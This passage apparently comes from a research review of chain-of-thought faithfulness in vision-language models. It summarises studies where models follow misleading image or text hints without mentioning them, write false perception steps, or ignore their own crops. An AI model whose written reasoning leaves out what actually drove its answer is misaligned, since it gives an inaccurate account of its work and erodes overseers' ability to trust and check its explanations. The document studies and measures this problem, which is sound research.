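Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured faithfulness in the first sense. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image, then divides a chain of thought into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. "The truck is red" is a perception step, while "so the answer must be B" is a reasoning step. The judge then checks each perception step against the image, and the main measure is the share of these steps that are false.

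To check the judge, two of the paper's authors annotated 300 chains by hand. The intraclass correlation between their counts and the judge's was 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for false ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second figure is only moderate, and it compares the number of false steps per chain, so the judge and a person could agree that a chain contains one false step but disagree about which one.

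Uppaal and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters each, all trained to reason from the same base model.

| Model | Test set | False perception steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 41.3% |
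| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 30.7% |

On MMVP, the model with the most false steps gave the most correct answers, and the model with the fewest false steps gave the fewest correct answers. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the steps are true, as it was for the masks in TbD.

Uppaal and colleagues also tried correcting the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged false steps, and ThinkLite-VL had up to three attempts to rewrite each one. On HallusionBench, false steps fell from 22.0% to 7.9%, and accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%. This suggests that the answers depend at least partly on the steps. But a flag from a stronger model also gives a hint about the image, which could improve the answer by itself. The drop in false steps may be somewhat exaggerated, since the flagging model and the judge are both versions of Claude and may miss the same errors.

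*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the image harder to ignore by asking models to compare two photographs. It has 3,000 pairs that differ in an object's color, position or presence. On pairs with several differences, the best of 12 models, GLM-4.5V, detected that the images differed 92.5% of the time, but its reasoning scored 58.3% for agreement with the actual differences. Detecting a difference is easier than describing it, so this gap doesn't show that the model identified the differences correctly and then misreported them.

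Lv and colleagues argue for such a dissociation, citing examples in which the model attended to the right region but described it wrongly. They interpret these descriptions as rationalizations that override what the model saw. A simpler explanation is that the model misread the region, as MAC did when its attention map marked a gray cylinder but it answered "cube".

### Influences that the steps leave out

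A cue-acknowledgement test addresses the second sense of faithfulness. The experimenter adds a hint that favors a wrong answer, then checks whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) compared hints in the text with hints in the image. Models mentioned subtle image hints less often than explicit text hints, according to a summary in *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026).

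Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested four small open models. One task asks for the color of one polygon among several, with a list of possible answers. Some versions add a hint that favors a wrong answer, either as a sentence or as marks on the image that leave the polygon itself unchanged. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly calls an eight-sided polygon purple without a hint. With either hint, it answers "red", and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

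The comparison covers only questions that a model had answered correctly without hints. An error is "silent" if the model chose the recommended wrong option without mentioning any hint.

| Model | Questions | Errors with marks | Silent | Errors with marks and text | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
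| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

Adding the text hint made Qwen2.5-VL mention the hints much more often but no less likely to follow them. Silent errors fell from 80% to 12%, while total errors rose from 88% to 98%. Mentioning a hint also doesn't show whether the model rejected it. When given both hints, Qwen3.5 mentioned a hint in all 48 responses and followed the hints in half of them.

A response can also mention one influence and omit another. Qwen2.5-VL made 49 errors when given both hints, and in 35 of them its reasoning mentioned only the text. The marks alone had misled the model on 44 of the 50 questions, so many of these explanations probably left out a hint that would have changed the answer by itself.

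Newer commercial models also made errors by following hints they didn't mention. Given both hints, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. On 34 polygon questions, it made 12 errors by following the hints and didn't mention them in six. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 15 such errors in 36 questions and didn't mention the hints in two, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made 20 in 42 and acknowledged the hints every time. GPT-6 Luna didn't follow the hints at all on photographs with recolored objects. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models, because the samples are small and how often a model leaves the hints unmentioned depends heavily on the task.

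A language model labelled each response by whether it mentioned a hint. Its labels matched the final human labels in 54 of 55 checks for image hints and all 58 for text hints, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

Asking for disclosure did not reliably help. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-VL to list its evidence and acknowledge any hints, silent errors on 40 polygon questions fell from six to none, but the model still made 39 errors. On the recolored photographs, the same request raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

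A silent error shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, because the hint changed the answer and the text doesn't mention the hint. But it doesn't show that the answer didn't depend on the written steps. The hint may lead the model to write "The polygon is red", and that sentence may then lead it to answer "red". In that case the steps helped produce the answer, but the trace doesn't explain why one of them was wrong. Zaman and Srivastava, whom Rahimiakbar and colleagues cite, make a similar point in defense of chains of thought.

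### Changing the text or the crop

To test whether the answer depends on the steps, an experimenter has to change them. Liu and colleagues did this with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner on V\* Bench. In one condition, they used GPT-4o to insert a mistake into the written steps, such as the wrong color for the object in question. In the other, they kept the text the same but replaced the original crop with one from a different part of the image. The third model in the table is their own, which they trained to choose better crops.

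| Model | Accuracy | Change after text mistake | Change after crop swap | Crops sufficient for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | −13.1 points | −1.0 points | 59.4% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4% | −8.2 points | −1.6 points | 41.0% |
| Trained to choose better crops | 91.1% | −17.8 points | −3.7 points | 75.9% |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, the effect of swapping the crop was too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore their crops and rely on the text. The last column supports the claim that they largely ignore their crops. GPT-4o could answer only 41.0% of the questions correctly from Pixel-Reasoner's crops alone, so at least 46% of Pixel-Reasoner's answers were correct even though its crops were not enough for GPT-4o. Human annotators gave similar ratings.

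The swap may still understate the influence of the crops. If the model looked at the original crop and wrote "The cart is green", that sentence remains after the swap, and the model can answer from it. The experiment therefore measures only what the crop adds beyond the text. Holding MAC's later attention maps fixed has the same limitation.

The text also affects the answers less than it first appears to. DeepEyes still answered about 76% of questions correctly when its own reasoning contained a mistake that pointed to a wrong option, presumably because it could recover the answer from the original image, which was still available. For most questions, then, neither the text nor the crop was necessary.

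Even when edited text does change the answer, the model may only be copying an answer from it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with 50 recolored photographs and misleading hints. Before Qwen2.5-VL chose its final answer, they supplied different beginnings for its response:

- With the reasoning it had written under the misleading hints, it answered three questions correctly.
- With the reasoning it had written without the hints, it answered 30 correctly.
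- With only the answer it had given without the hints, it answered 38 correctly.
- With the reasoning written without hints but with the answer removed, it answered one correctly.

The good reasoning helped less than the answer alone. Removing the answer left mostly generic text, so the last result doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning would be useless. But it does mean that an experiment like Liu and colleagues' can't distinguish a model that follows an argument from one that copies the wrong option named in the edited text. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, also found that incorrect reasoning traces made models less robust and less confident, and copying could partly explain that effect too.

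A stricter test would edit a reasoning step so that the answer should change, without stating the new answer. Suppose a model writes that there are three dogs on the left and two on the right. The experimenter could change "three" to "four", delete everything after that sentence and let the model continue. If the model adds the two numbers, it should answer 6, which appears neither in the text nor in the original answer. An answer of 5 would suggest that it had counted the dogs some other way.

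Liu and colleagues trained their own model with an additional reward:

reward = accuracy + format + α × s × m

Here s is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise, m is larger for smaller crops, and α is a weight. Without m, the model earned the reward by "cropping" the entire image. With m, the crops improved, and swapping them had a small but statistically significant effect on V\* Bench, though text mistakes still had a much larger effect.

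### When the model can react to a false picture

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, let the later steps change as well. The models can use a separate program to highlight an object, draw a line or enlarge a region, and then continue reasoning from the resulting picture. In the test condition, the program returns a natural-looking but false picture. They tested GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,200 questions each.

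False pictures lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 to 4.5 points compared with ordinary ones. On questions about three-dimensional scenes, average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 50.0%. Overall, 32.7% to 54.2% of answers changed, depending on the model, although some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

This effect is larger than the one Liu and colleagues found for crops, but the two tests differ in more than the models used. A false picture can suggest a wrong answer, whereas a crop from elsewhere may only be irrelevant. The models in the second test could also write new steps in response to the picture, so the measured effect includes any influence the picture had through the text.

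A model can depend on a picture without benefiting from it. Drawings lowered GPT-5.5's average accuracy from 50.2% with written reasoning alone to 44.6%, and false drawings lowered it further to 42.3%. Three of the four models did better with written reasoning alone. One problem is that the program often failed to draw what the models had specified. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) reports more benefit from intermediate pictures. Models in its experiments did better with these pictures than with text descriptions of them, especially on difficult questions.

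### Changing what the explanation cites

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes a test that extracts the visual details mentioned in a model's explanation, edits them in the original image with an image generator and asks the question again. If the model says that a man is surfing because he has a surfboard, the test might remove the surfboard.

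The answer may reasonably stay the same, since the wave and the man's posture also suggest surfing. The scoring instructions in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) allow this but require the new explanation to stop citing the surfboard. The 2025 paper found substantial faithfulness gaps in several models on 120 questions that require outside knowledge.

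In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat and colleagues (2026) also compare explanations and answers after removing visual evidence. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) change the text and images in questions about chest X-rays, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mislead a doctor.

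If a model still cites a surfboard after an edit removes it, its explanation is not based on the new image. Passing this test is weaker evidence of faithfulness because, as in other deletion tests, the edit may affect the answer and the explanation separately.

### Consistency with itself or with its computation

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that tests like these measure a model's self-consistency, not whether its explanation matches its inner computation. The tests compare what the model writes in different situations, and those outputs can be consistent even when the explanation doesn't match the computation.

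For example, a model might answer "yellow" for a banana because it has learned that bananas are usually yellow, but write "The banana in the picture is yellow" as its explanation. If an experimenter makes the banana green, the unusual color may cause the model to use the picture, so that its explanation and answer both change to "green". The two responses are consistent with each other and with the pictures, but the first explanation still misstated how the model reached its answer.

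The contradiction rates in *SPD-Faith Bench* also show that consistency can be misleading. Lv and colleagues asked models whether two photographs were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself by answering "yes" to both questions on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Lv and colleagues conclude that uncertainty leads to contradictions. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs. MiniCPM-V-2.6's rate fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 10.9% on hard ones, probably because it missed the small differences and consistently said that the photographs were the same.

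The objection is weaker against edits to the written steps. A model computes its later tokens from the earlier ones, so the text is an intermediate result, much like the map that an experimenter copies in an interchange intervention. If changing the text changes the answer, the answer depended on the text. It is still uncertain which part of the text the model used, and whether the model used it in the way the words imply. Liu and colleagues describe their test as a diagnostic probe, not strict causal identification.

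The objection also matters less when a test reveals a specific omission. If marks on an image change a model's answer about a polygon's color from purple to red, an explanation that mentions only the polygon's supposed color is incomplete. Researchers can establish this without knowing the model's inner computation, though they would need to know it to explain how the marks had their effect.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, similar to what Wu and Mooney did with image regions. The comparison tests more than the wording, but an answer and an explanation can draw on the same parts of the input and use them differently.

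For three of their models, Rahimiakbar and colleagues took the internal state just before the final answer in a run with misleading marks and copied it into a text-only prompt with no reasoning steps. Compared with copying a state from a run without marks, this raised the probability of the recommended wrong option by 38.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 8.3 for Qwen3.5 and 48.5 for InternVL. For Qwen2.5-VL, the probability rose whether or not the original response had mentioned the marks.

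The copied state therefore contained information about the wrong answer even when the written reasoning left out its source. But the model was about to answer from this state, and the probabilities in the original runs shifted by similar amounts, so Rahimiakbar and colleagues don't claim that the models were aware of the marks or that the experiment shows how the marks led to the original answers.
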